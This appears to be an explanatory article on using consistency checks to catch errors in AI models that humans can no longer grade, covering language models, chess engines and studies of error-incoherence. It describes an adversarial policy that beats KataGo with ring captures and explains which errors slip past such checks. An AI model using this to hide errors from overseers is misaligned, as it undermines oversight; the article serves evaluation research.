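# Where the Contradictions That Remain in Stronger AI Models Are Found

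## What does it mean for a stronger model to keep contradicting itself?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes contradict themselves by giving answers that cannot all be true. More capable models usually do this less often than weaker ones, but they still do it. The remaining contradictions matter because people can recognise them without knowing the right answer. This makes them one of the few kinds of mistake people could still catch in a model whose work they can no longer grade.

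Suppose a user asks a model how likely a bill is to pass this year, and the model answers 60%. In a separate conversation, another user asks how likely the bill is to fail, and the model again answers 60%. The two chances should add up to 100%, but these add up to 120%, so at least one answer is wrong. We can't tell which from the numbers alone. If the real chance of passage is 60%, the second answer is wrong. If it is 40%, the first is wrong, and if it is 10%, both are.

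Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a similar example, in which a forecaster gives the Democratic and Republican parties a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. They point out that a trader could profit by betting against such a forecaster. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any forecast that breaks the rules of probability, another forecast obeys them and scores better on accuracy however events turn out. This holds for every continuous scoring rule under which forecasters do best by stating their honest probabilities.

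The Brier score is one such rule. It squares the distance between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and adds the results, so lower is better. The 60/60 forecast scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether the bill passes or fails. A 50/50 forecast scores 0.50 either way, which is slightly better. But obeying the rules of probability does not make a forecaster good. One who says 90% for passage and 10% for failure is consistent, yet scores 1.62 if the bill fails.

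### The general form of a consistency check

A consistency check compares a model's answers to related questions, or to the same question asked repeatedly, and flags sets of answers that cannot all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the general form in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester chooses inputs x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy a relation P, which a person can verify, and knows that whenever P holds between the inputs, a relation Q must hold between the true answers y₁, …, yₙ. If Q does not hold between the model's answers, at least one of them is false.

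In the example of the bill, P is "the second question is the negation of the first" and Q is "the two probabilities add up to 100%". The same form covers many other checks:

| Check | P: how the questions relate | Q: what must hold between the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | They are the same question | The answers agree |
| Paraphrase | They differ in wording but not in meaning | The answers agree |
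| Negation | One asks whether an event happens, the other whether it does not | The probabilities add up to 100% |
| Consequence | The first event cannot happen without the second | The second event is at least as probable as the first |
| Bayes' rule | They ask about A, B, A given B, and B given A | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) |

The tester can check for contradictions without knowing the true answers, which researchers call the ground truth, so the method works even where there is no trusted answer key. Software engineers have long used the same method, which they call metamorphic testing. For example, a programmer who does not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits can still check that a program returns the same value for the sine of π − 1.234.

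A failed check proves that there is an error somewhere, but passing doesn't show that the answers are correct. A model that answered 50% to every question about the future would always pass the paraphrase, negation and Bayes' rule checks, yet it would be useless as a forecaster. Even a failed check proves an error only if P really holds. If a rewording slightly changes what the question asks, two different answers may both be right, which is why Fluri and colleagues reviewed their machine-written paraphrases by hand.

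### Resampling, paraphrase and logical checks

The simplest way to check whether a model contradicts itself is to ask it the same question again. Language models normally choose each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the answer can change between attempts. A model's modal answer is the one it gives most often over repeated samples, and its flip rate is the share of samples that differ from that answer. If a model says "yes" 17 times out of 20 and "no" three times, its flip rate is 15%. Answer entropy measures how widely the answers spread. It is the sum of −p log p over all the different answers, where p is each answer's share of the samples. Using natural logarithms, it is zero when every sample agrees and about 0.42 for the 17–3 split. Both measures can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

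Recent models usually answer clear questions consistently, but they still contradict themselves on some. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 175 questions from each of 16 OpenAI and Anthropic chat models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Another model acted as judge and sorted the answers into mutually incompatible positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. Some of the remaining contradictions may be errors by the judge, since its verdicts on whether a set of answers held one position or several matched only 92% of the time when it judged the same sets again in shuffled order.

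Graham and colleagues chose their questions to exclude two harmless reasons a model might change its answer. One is ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings and the model takes it differently on different attempts. The other is indifference, where the model has no preference between two options but must name one, so it may name the other next time. Small changes in a probability are also harmless. Paleka and colleagues note that nobody would reject an election model for giving 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They count a violation only if it is at least about as serious as giving the two main parties a combined probability of 110%.

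Paraphrase checks reword a question without changing its meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling turned off so that only the wording could change the answer. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across all the wordings. Not all of these differences are contradictions. Answers to the factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that answers one wording and declines another counts as unstable even though it hasn't contradicted itself. The grading also misses some contradictions, since a model that gives two different wrong answers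 counts as stable.

Logical checks compare answers to questions that differ in content or logical form. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short reasoning questions and reformulated each one four times, for instance by adding a double negation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 86.6% of the 350 questions.

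### Errors that move and errors that stay put

Resampling can only catch errors that change from one attempt to the next. Statisticians split a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes. Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. If it answers Sydney every time, its error is all bias. If it answers Canberra six times, Sydney twice and Melbourne twice, its error is variance around the right answer, and even a tester who knows no geography can tell that some of the answers are wrong.

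Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, draw the same line between individual wrong answers. A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats every time someone samples the question, and an inconsistent error is one that changes. In their experiments they compared the model's default answer with 15 further samples and called an error self-consistent only if all 16 meant the same thing. (A different quantity, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that is variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use it as their main measure, and Graham and colleagues dispute it, partly because a share can rise while the amount of scatter falls.)

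A self-consistent error can still fail a logical check. The model that gives 60% to both questions about the bill may do so on every attempt. Resampling would then miss the error, but the negation check would catch it. A logical check only works, though, if the wrong answer conflicts with another of the model's answers. If a model holds a mistaken belief and answers all the related questions to match, comparing its answers won't expose the mistake. If the mistake affects a whole class of inputs and the model's overseers don't know about it either, the model has a blind spot.

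### Three ways for contradictions to become rarer

A stronger model does not necessarily contradict itself less. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that larger models are not always more consistent than smaller ones on logical tests. When a stronger model does contradict itself less, the decline could take any of three forms.

Contradictions may have become rarer by the same factor everywhere. In that case, the stronger model contradicts itself in the same places as the weaker model, but less often.

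Alternatively, most of the remaining contradictions may be concentrated in a few kinds of question. In that case, the stronger model has hardly improved on those questions but has nearly stopped contradicting itself on others.

Finally, contradictions may have disappeared through conversion, in which the model stops contradicting itself because it has settled on a wrong answer. Training that pushes a model towards its most common answer makes its answers more consistent whether or not that answer is right. Turning off random sampling has much the same effect without any training. It removes nearly all the variation between samples, so on every question where the most common answer was wrong, an inconsistent error becomes a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues report figures consistent with this. Among the open models they compared, inconsistent errors became much less frequent with size,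 while self-consistent errors held level or rose slightly. These totals do not show that individual errors changed from one kind to the other, since larger models could also have fixed some errors and acquired new ones.

### Where could contradictions concentrate?

"Hard questions" is the natural guess, but it runs together at least three things.

The contradictions that remain in stronger models may be concentrated on difficult questions. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a reference model reasoned about each. As models grew, the share of error due to scatter fell on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy and rests on the disputed measure. Any test of this pattern must define difficulty independently of contradictions. Otherwise, models would contradict themselves on hard questions by definition.

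Ground truth can also be scarce for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would have reoffended if released. On other legal questions, people disagree about the right decision. A competition problem in mathematics can be extremely hard and still have a known answer, whereas "Will India have more than ten million inhabitants in 2040?" is very easy but can't be checked yet. One reason to expect trouble where trusted answers are missing is that developers have less to train against.

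The remaining axis is the complexity of the relation being tested. Gu and Chen's benchmark takes a question that is easy for every current model, whether cats are mammals, and adds two or three negations. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, stayed correct on 98.7% of questions when the only change was to the passive voice. It stayed correct on 72.4% when the change was to a contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

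Fluri and colleagues found a similar split in forecasting. Serious violations of the negation check fell from 52.6% of cases with GPT-3.5-turbo to 10.9% with the stronger GPT-4, while serious violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. This only suggests that the remaining contradictions are concentrated in the more complex relation, because the Bayes figures come from just 51 sets of questions and the two checks use different scales. A violation of the negation check is serious if the gap is 20 percentage points. The Bayes score takes a square root, so a gap of four points between the two products that should be equal under Bayes' rule is enough.

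### An invented example

Suppose a tester asks a weak model and a strong model the same 1,000 questions, 900 easy and 100 hard, several times each. The weak model contradicts itself on 240 questions, 180 easy and 60 hard. The strong model contradicts itself on 60.

| | Easy questions with contradictions (of 900) | Hard questions with contradictions (of 100) | Former contradictions that are now stable wrong answers |
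|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 180 (20%) | 60 (60%) | – |
| Strong model, proportional shrinkage | 45 (5%) | 15 (15%) | 0 |
| Strong model, concentration | 9 (1%) | 51 (51%) | 0 |
| Strong model, conversion | 45 (5%) | 15 (15%) | 100 |

Contradictions on easy questions have fallen by a factor of 20, while those on hard questions have barely changed. The hard questions, which make up a tenth of the total, now account for 85% of all contradictions. Anyone who can tell easy questions from hard ones can detect this concentration without an answer key.

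Proportional shrinkage and conversion, however, produce the same counts, with 180 contradictions gone in both cases. In the example, proportional shrinkage means the model now gets all 180 of those questions right, while under conversion it gets 80 right and repeats a wrong answer on the other 100. A tester who has only the model's repeated answers cannot tell the two cases apart and would report the same fourfold improvement in both. Conversion could also have left counts other than 45 and 15, because it describes only what became of the contradictions that vanished. The remaining ones can have any distribution, including a concentrated one.

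Contradictions can shrink proportionally and still be unevenly spread. In the example, both the weak and the strong model contradict themselves three times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Finding more contradictions on hard questions in a single strong model therefore doesn't show that they have become concentrated there. To show that, a researcher has to test a weaker model on the same questions and see whether the ratio is higher in the strong model.

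## How are contradictions distributed in game engines that already outplay humans?

Chess engines are the clearest example of programs that people can no longer grade. The best ones beat every human player, so even a grandmaster often can't tell whether an engine's evaluation of a difficult position is right. But anyone who knows the rules can recognise two positions that must have the same value. Testers can also easily compare a weaker system with a stronger one on the same questions, because letting an engine search for longer makes it stronger.

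Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. By default, they let it examine 400 future positions, or nodes, per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Leela's evaluation estimates the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), with 0 as a draw.

Each of the four checks compares positions that should have the same value. The forced-move check uses positions where a player has only one legal move. Playing that move can't change who is winning, so the evaluation should be the same before and after. The recommended-move check does the same with the move Leela rates best, since the evaluation is supposed to assume best play from both sides. Position mirroring swaps White's and Black's set-ups, which should leave the player to move with the same chances. Board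 transformations rotate or reflect the whole board. This only works without pawns or castling, because pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started.

For the first three checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 artificial ones, with the same four pieces on each side, to test board transformations. They transformed each board seven times and recorded the largest gap. The table shows the share of positions where the gap exceeded each threshold.

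| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Leela is consistent most of the time, and large gaps are very rare. Board transformations produced the most failures, but this doesn't prove that rotation causes them, because the positions were unusual and taking the largest of several gaps gives each board more chances to fail. Mirroring produced the fewest failures, probably because Leela always scores a position from the point of view of the player to move, so the network may receive nearly the same input for both boards.

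In one position from a master-level game, with Black to move, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate. If the first estimate and the recommendation had both been right, Black's chance would have stayed near 68%.

Fluri and colleagues ran Leela in a deterministic mode, so it gave practically the same evaluation of the same board every time. Evaluating a board twice would therefore not have revealed these contradictions.

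### Do severe failures shrink faster than mild ones?

To see how consistency changes with strength, Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search.

| Search nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
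| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes multiplies the search by eight, but failures fell only by a factor of 3 at the lowest threshold, 5.2 at the next and about 6.6 at 0.25. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the results at each threshold lie close to a straight line once the engine does any real searching. This means that the share of failures is roughly c × N^−a, where N is the number of nodes and a is the slope of the line. The exponent a is the logarithm of the reduction divided by the logarithm of 8:

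- above 0.05: ln 3 / ln 8 ≈ 0.53
- above 0.1: ln 5.2 / ln 8 ≈ 0.79
- above 0.25: ln 6.6 / ln 8 ≈ 0.91

Larger failures disappear faster than mild ones as search increases. At these rates, halving the failures above 0.05 takes about 3.7 times as much search, while halving those above 0.25 takes about 2.1 times as much. The difference between the last two exponents may be due to rounding, since 0.2% and 0.03% have only one significant digit. The true exponent at 0.25 could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.11, but both exponents are clearly higher than 0.53. Above 0.5, there are too few failures to fit a line.

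Extra search did not shrink every gap by the same proportion. If it had, and by enough to explain the threefold fall at 0.05, the other two columns would also have fallen about threefold, based on the spread of gaps at 400 nodes. They fell five- to sevenfold. Some of the mild gaps may also be legitimate, because an accurate evaluation changes slightly as the game nears its end, and no amount of search would remove that change.

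Fluri and colleagues also ran board transformations on 50,000 random artificial boards at 1,600 nodes, which allows a rough comparison between kinds of position. At 400 nodes, the recommended-move check found gaps above 0.05 in 19.5% of positions and the transformation check found them in 20.2%. At 1,600 nodes, the shares were 10.5% and 15.0%. The share of positions with gaps above 0.1 fell from 2.6% to 1.0% in the recommended-move check, but only from 6.1% to 3.8% in the transformation check. As Leela got stronger, a growing share of its contradictions came from artificial positions unlike those in master games. This concentration is modest, and two checks can't separate the effect of unusual positions from the effect of rotating them.

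### Guided search against random search

Random sampling is inefficient for finding failures that occur once in several thousand positions, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with 1,000 random boards and measures the gap between the engine's evaluations of each board and of the same board rotated by 180 degrees. It then favours the boards with the largest gaps, swaps pieces between pairs of them, and makes small random changes, such as moving one piece to a neighbouring square. After up to 20 rounds it starts again with new boards, and it stops once it has examined 50,000. The table compares three runs of the algorithm with random sampling, all at 1,600 nodes.

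| Search method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Guided, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Guided, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Guided, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times as many failures, which matches the first run at the 0.75 threshold. The ratio was about 20 in the second run, but both ratios are imprecise because 0.01% of 50,000 boards is only about five.

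If this kind of search finds severe failures more often than random sampling does, those failures must be clustered. The algorithm learns only from the gaps it has already measured, so it can beat random sampling only if the descendants of a bad board, which resemble it, tend to be bad too. A search that could inspect the network's internal workings might also find isolated failures. The clusters need not be small or easy to describe, and they could simply reflect which pieces are on the board.

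The totals may also overstate the clustering. One of the algorithm's random changes rotates a board by 180 degrees, which turns a failing pair into the same pair in reverse order. Unless Fluri and colleagues removed these repeats, they counted some failures twice.

Guided search found fewer mild failures than random sampling, 8.9% against 15.0% in the first run, but a larger share of its failures were severe. About one failure in 45 exceeded 0.5 in that run, compared with about one in 300 among random boards. So mild failures are common almost everywhere, and the places with the worst failures are not simply the places with the most failures. Part of the difference in mild failures may come from how they were measured. If the random baseline took the largest gap over seven transformations, as the main experiment did, it had more chances to pass the lowest threshold than guided search, which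 used a single rotation.

These results all come from Leela at one strength. Severe failures cluster when it searches 1,600 nodes, but the runs don't show whether they clustered less when Leela was weaker.

### Stockfish contradicts itself in different places

Stockfish, another superhuman engine, searches differently and comes in two versions. One evaluates positions with a small neural network. The other, which Fluri and colleagues call classical, uses rules that chess experts wrote by hand. The researchers adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about evenly against Leela at 400 nodes, which took about 81,000 nodes for the neural version and about 4.1 million for the classical one. They also ran the classical version at 81,000 nodes, where it is much weaker. The table shows the share of positions with gaps above 0.5.

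| Check | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Classical, 81,000 nodes | Classical, 4.1 million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Position mirroring | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Forced moves | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Board transformations | 1.8% | 6.9% | 0.4% |

These rates can't be compared directly with Leela's, which look much better, because the two engines use different scales. Stockfish's scale makes its gaps larger because it reports a win as certain once its advantage is large enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate.

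The comparisons within Stockfish are more informative. The versions in the first and last columns are about equally strong, yet the neural version has two to five times as many large gaps, so playing strength doesn't determine how often an engine contradicts itself. More search again helped most with severe failures. On the three checks that use master games, the larger search budget reduced the number of gaps above 0.5 in the classical version by a factor of about five or six, but the number above 0.05 by a factor of only about 1.5.

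But the engines' failures were distributed differently. Leela is most reliable on the mirroring check, whereas Stockfish fails it about as often as the recommended-move check. Extra search helped classical Stockfish most on board transformations, where large gaps fell by a factor of 17. It had helped Leela least on those positions. Where contradictions persist depends at least partly on how an engine works, not only on which positions are difficult.

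Researchers disagree about whether Stockfish's contradictions matter. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated a study by Méndez and colleagues, which had reported many inconsistencies in Stockfish when it looked only ten half-moves ahead. They obtained the same results under the same conditions, but most of the inconsistencies disappeared when they used positions from real games and a search depth of 20 half-moves. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, they always found a depth beyond which the checks no longer failed.

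They also traced the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, which changes the branches the engine explores first. When they forced the same order on both boards at depth 10, 95% of the differences on random positions vanished. They conclude that the inconsistencies are a normal feature of the search and not a bug worth fixing. This is a reasonable view for people who maintain a chess engine, but at least one of any two contradictory evaluations is still wrong at the depth where the engine stopped.

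Their results also show how much the choice of scale matters. On random positions, increasing the search depth from 10 to 20 reduced the median gap between mirrored boards from 0.10 to 0 on Stockfish's own scale, but the average gap rose from 3.23 to 3.66 because a few very large contradictions remained after most had gone. Gaps of 100 or more occurred in over 3% of random positions and 0.4% of positions from real games, always because Stockfish had found a checkmate on one board and not on the other. In many of these positions, one side was probably winning easily. On a scale that stops at 1, as in the experiments by Fluri and colleagues, two evaluations that both predict a near-certain win would hardly differ. With more search, the same engine could therefore appear to have fewer severe contradictions on one scale and larger ones on another.

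### The blind spot in KataGo

In the board game Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker is generally bad at Go and loses to human amateurs.

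KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of these games. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. KataGo's users hadn't noticed the flaw. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited it.

More training did not simply remove the flaw. The finished attack worked against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against an earlier one. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a 65% win rate for a new ring attack against the network of December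 2023. The developers then added positions from that attack to the training data, but another version of the attack won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

The recorded games suggest that whether a consistency check would have exposed the flaw depends on the check. Evaluating the same position again would reveal little, because KataGo would probably repeat its confident mistake. Rotating the board probably wouldn't help either. Go's rules are the same in every direction, and a rotated ring is still a ring, so KataGo would tend to misjudge both boards in the same way. By default, KataGo averages its evaluations of rotated and reflected boards when it chooses moves, which reduces the effect of differences between them but can't correct an error they share.

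A check that follows the game forward has a better chance. If KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning, plays its recommended move and then estimates that it is losing, the two estimates contradict each other. But the check would have to reach a position shortly before the capture. Earlier in the game, KataGo's planning misses the danger, so it may recommend moves for both players that never lead to the capture, and its estimates would stay consistent. Ordinary games would seldom contain such positions. The attacker's games do, but anyone who has those games has already found the flaw by looking at who won.

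A tester could also compare two positions that differ only in whether the ring is closed. Wang and colleagues used such a pair to study KataGo's network, with a single stone breaking the ring on one of the boards. If an expert could establish that the extra stone doesn't change who should win, a large difference between the evaluations would reveal an error. But the tester would first have to suspect that rings matter.

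Comparing KataGo with other engines might not have helped much. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, ring attacks also work against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. They even work against a program built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network these engines don't use.

### From game engines to language models

In both games, the system had a reliable training signal because the rules determine the result of every finished game. Wang and colleagues used the same signal to find KataGo's blind spot, by rewarding a program for winning. Disputed legal questions and forecasts about 2040 have no comparable signal. Consistency checks are also less ambiguous in chess than in language, because the rules guarantee that a mirrored position has the same value, whereas two wordings of a question may not mean exactly the same thing.

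Fluri and colleagues made Leela stronger by giving the same network more time, which is closer to letting a language model reason for longer than to training a better one. Their exponents therefore don't predict how contradictions will change from one generation of language models to the next.

Language models can fail the same chess checks for different reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao et al., 2025) tested six models from late 2025, five of them without a reasoning step, on evaluating chess positions written in standard notation. Two evaluations counted as consistent if they differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of pairs when the second version described the same position in ordinary English, 73.2% when it was a left-right reflection, and 2.8% when it was a 180-degree rotation of a pawnless board. No model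 scored above 10.6% on the rotations.

The language models often failed before judging the position, so the resemblance to Leela's trouble with artificial boards is partly superficial. In 1,324 answers across the six models, they rejected a legal rotated position as illegal or impossible, and in 818 cases they claimed that one side had more than one king, though every rotated board had exactly one king of each colour. The rotation had reversed the order of the notation, and the models misread it. Leela receives the board directly and can't make this kind of mistake, so a language model's contradictions may depend on how a question is written as well as on its content.

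## Do contradictions gather on hard questions as language models grow?

Testing whether contradictions gather on hard questions requires models of several sizes that have all answered the same questions many times. Hägele and colleagues collected such data in the summer of 2025 for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will go wrong by consistently pursuing a goal their developers didn't intend, or by being a "hot mess" that fails differently on every attempt. They concluded that larger models tend to be more incoherent on the hardest questions.

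In October 2026, Graham and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that larger models contradict themselves less often, even on the hardest questions. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one describes the make-up of a model's errors, while this one counts its contradictions.

### How the experiment divides up a model's errors

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on each question into two parts:

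error = bias² + variance

The square comes from the textbook formula for numerical predictions, and from here on "bias" means the whole squared term. They calculate error-incoherence, the variance share, over a whole set of questions:

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

The ratio is 0 if the model makes the same errors on every attempt, and 1 if all its error is scatter around the right answer. It is calculated by summing over questions before dividing, so questions the model often gets wrong count for more than those it nearly always gets right.

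Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training many models on different data and comparing their predictions. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and asked it every question at least 30 times. On multiple-choice tests, they preceded each question with ten different sets of worked examples and took three samples with each set, so some of the scatter they measured comes from changing the examples rather than from random sampling. They found that 30 samples were enough for stable averages over a whole test, but not necessarily for individual questions, where further sampling can always produce another rare answer.

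The main comparison of model sizes used Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models answered 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and reasoned in writing before each answer.

The researchers sorted the questions into five equal groups by difficulty, using how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about each one. This is a plausible measure of what is difficult for a model, because accuracy fell as reasoning became longer. It differs from what people find difficult, though. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science whose questions human experts rated for difficulty, the models reasoned for about equally long in the three hardest categories.

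### What happened as the models grew

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose, rather noisily, on the hardest, because bias and variance fell at different rates. Bias fell at a similar rate in all five groups of questions, while variance fell quickly on easy questions and much more slowly on hard ones. In the hardest group, variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error. The same analysis on GPQA showed the same pattern.

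They also tested two families of open models not built to reason at length, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest group of MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with model size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.

In another experiment, which didn't divide questions into easy and hard, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Random sampling was off, so the variance came from different starting points. The lowest point is the same wherever a run begins, so two runs that end in different places contradict each other. However, the experiment can't show which questions tend to produce contradictions.

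### Longer reasoning and more scatter

Besides Qwen3, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The most consistent trend was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took on a programming task, the larger the share of its error that was variance. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted this share better than model size did.

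This could simply mean that models reason longer about harder questions. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question into those shorter and longer than the median. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. If so, the extra scatter would reflect the questions and not the models. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about how models think, but the explanation would still help locate contradictions, because it suggests that they gather on questions where someone can argue at length for several answers.

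Longer reasoning sometimes comes with less scatter. When Hägele and colleagues used the models' settings to make them reason longer on every question, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Similarly, in the chess results, Leela contradicted itself less when it had more time to search. By contrast, when a model reasons longer than usual about one question, that is more likely to be a sign that it is struggling.

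### Averaging removes scatter but not bias

Developers can reduce variance without training a better model by ensembling, which means asking the same question several times and averaging the answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged these in groups of up to 32 and compared ten groups of the same size.

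Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, while bias stayed the same. Statistical theory predicts both results, because averaging independent answers partly cancels their random errors but keeps any error they all share.

Suppose that 60% of a model's error is variance and 40% is bias. Averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 1.9% of the original error and leaves the bias at 40%. The total error falls by 58%, and error-incoherence falls from 60% to about 4%. The averaged system repeats nearly the same probabilities, and nearly all of its remaining error, every time, so resampling it would reveal almost none of that error.

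A tester who wants to find contradictions needs the separate answers, because averaging them hides the disagreement between them.

### What error-incoherence counts

Graham and colleagues object that error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes more consistent. The reason lies in how the formula treats multiple-choice answers.

In the experiments with Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, each sample is a single letter, which Hägele and colleagues treat as a probability of 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. They score each sample by its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct option. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, they replace each zero with δ = 10⁻¹². A correct sample then has a loss of practically zero, and a wrong one has a loss of L = −ln δ ≈ 27.6.

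Let g be the share of samples that choose the correct answer, and m the share that choose the most common answer. Graham and colleagues give simple approximations for all three quantities.

The error is approximately (1 − g)L, because a fraction 1 − g of the samples is wrong and each wrong sample has a loss of L.

**Bias ≈ (m − g)L.** The method first combines all the samples into one central answer by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. If a share p of the samples chooses an option, its average logarithm is −(1 − p)L, so its weight is e^(−(1 − p)L). L is so large that the modal answer gets nearly all the weight. With nine samples, a lead of one vote gives an option more than 20 times the weight of its nearest rival. The method then scales the weights to add up to 1, which roughly means dividing by the modal answer's weight. Bias is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's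 scaled weight, which is about (1 − g)L − (1 − m)L = (m − g)L, where m and g are the shares of samples that choose the modal answer and the correct answer.

Variance is the error left after subtracting bias, or approximately (1 − g)L − (m − g)L = (1 − m)L.

The flip rate is 1 − m, and the error rate is 1 − g. Dividing variance by error cancels L, so error-incoherence over a whole test is roughly the number of samples that differ from the modal answer divided by the number of wrong samples.

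If the model's most common answer to a question is correct, these two numbers are the same, because every sample that differs from it is an error. The question's error-incoherence is then about 1, even if the model rarely errs. For example, if a model gives the right answer eight times in nine, g and m are both 8/9, and error-incoherence is (1/9)/(1/9) = 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine and the right answer once, m is 8/9, g is 1/9, and error-incoherence is (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125.

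Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running the original code on four invented sets of nine answers. The table also lists the flip rate and answer entropy of each set.

| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Flip rate | Answer entropy | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 0.35 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 11% | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 56% | 1.06 | 0.997 |
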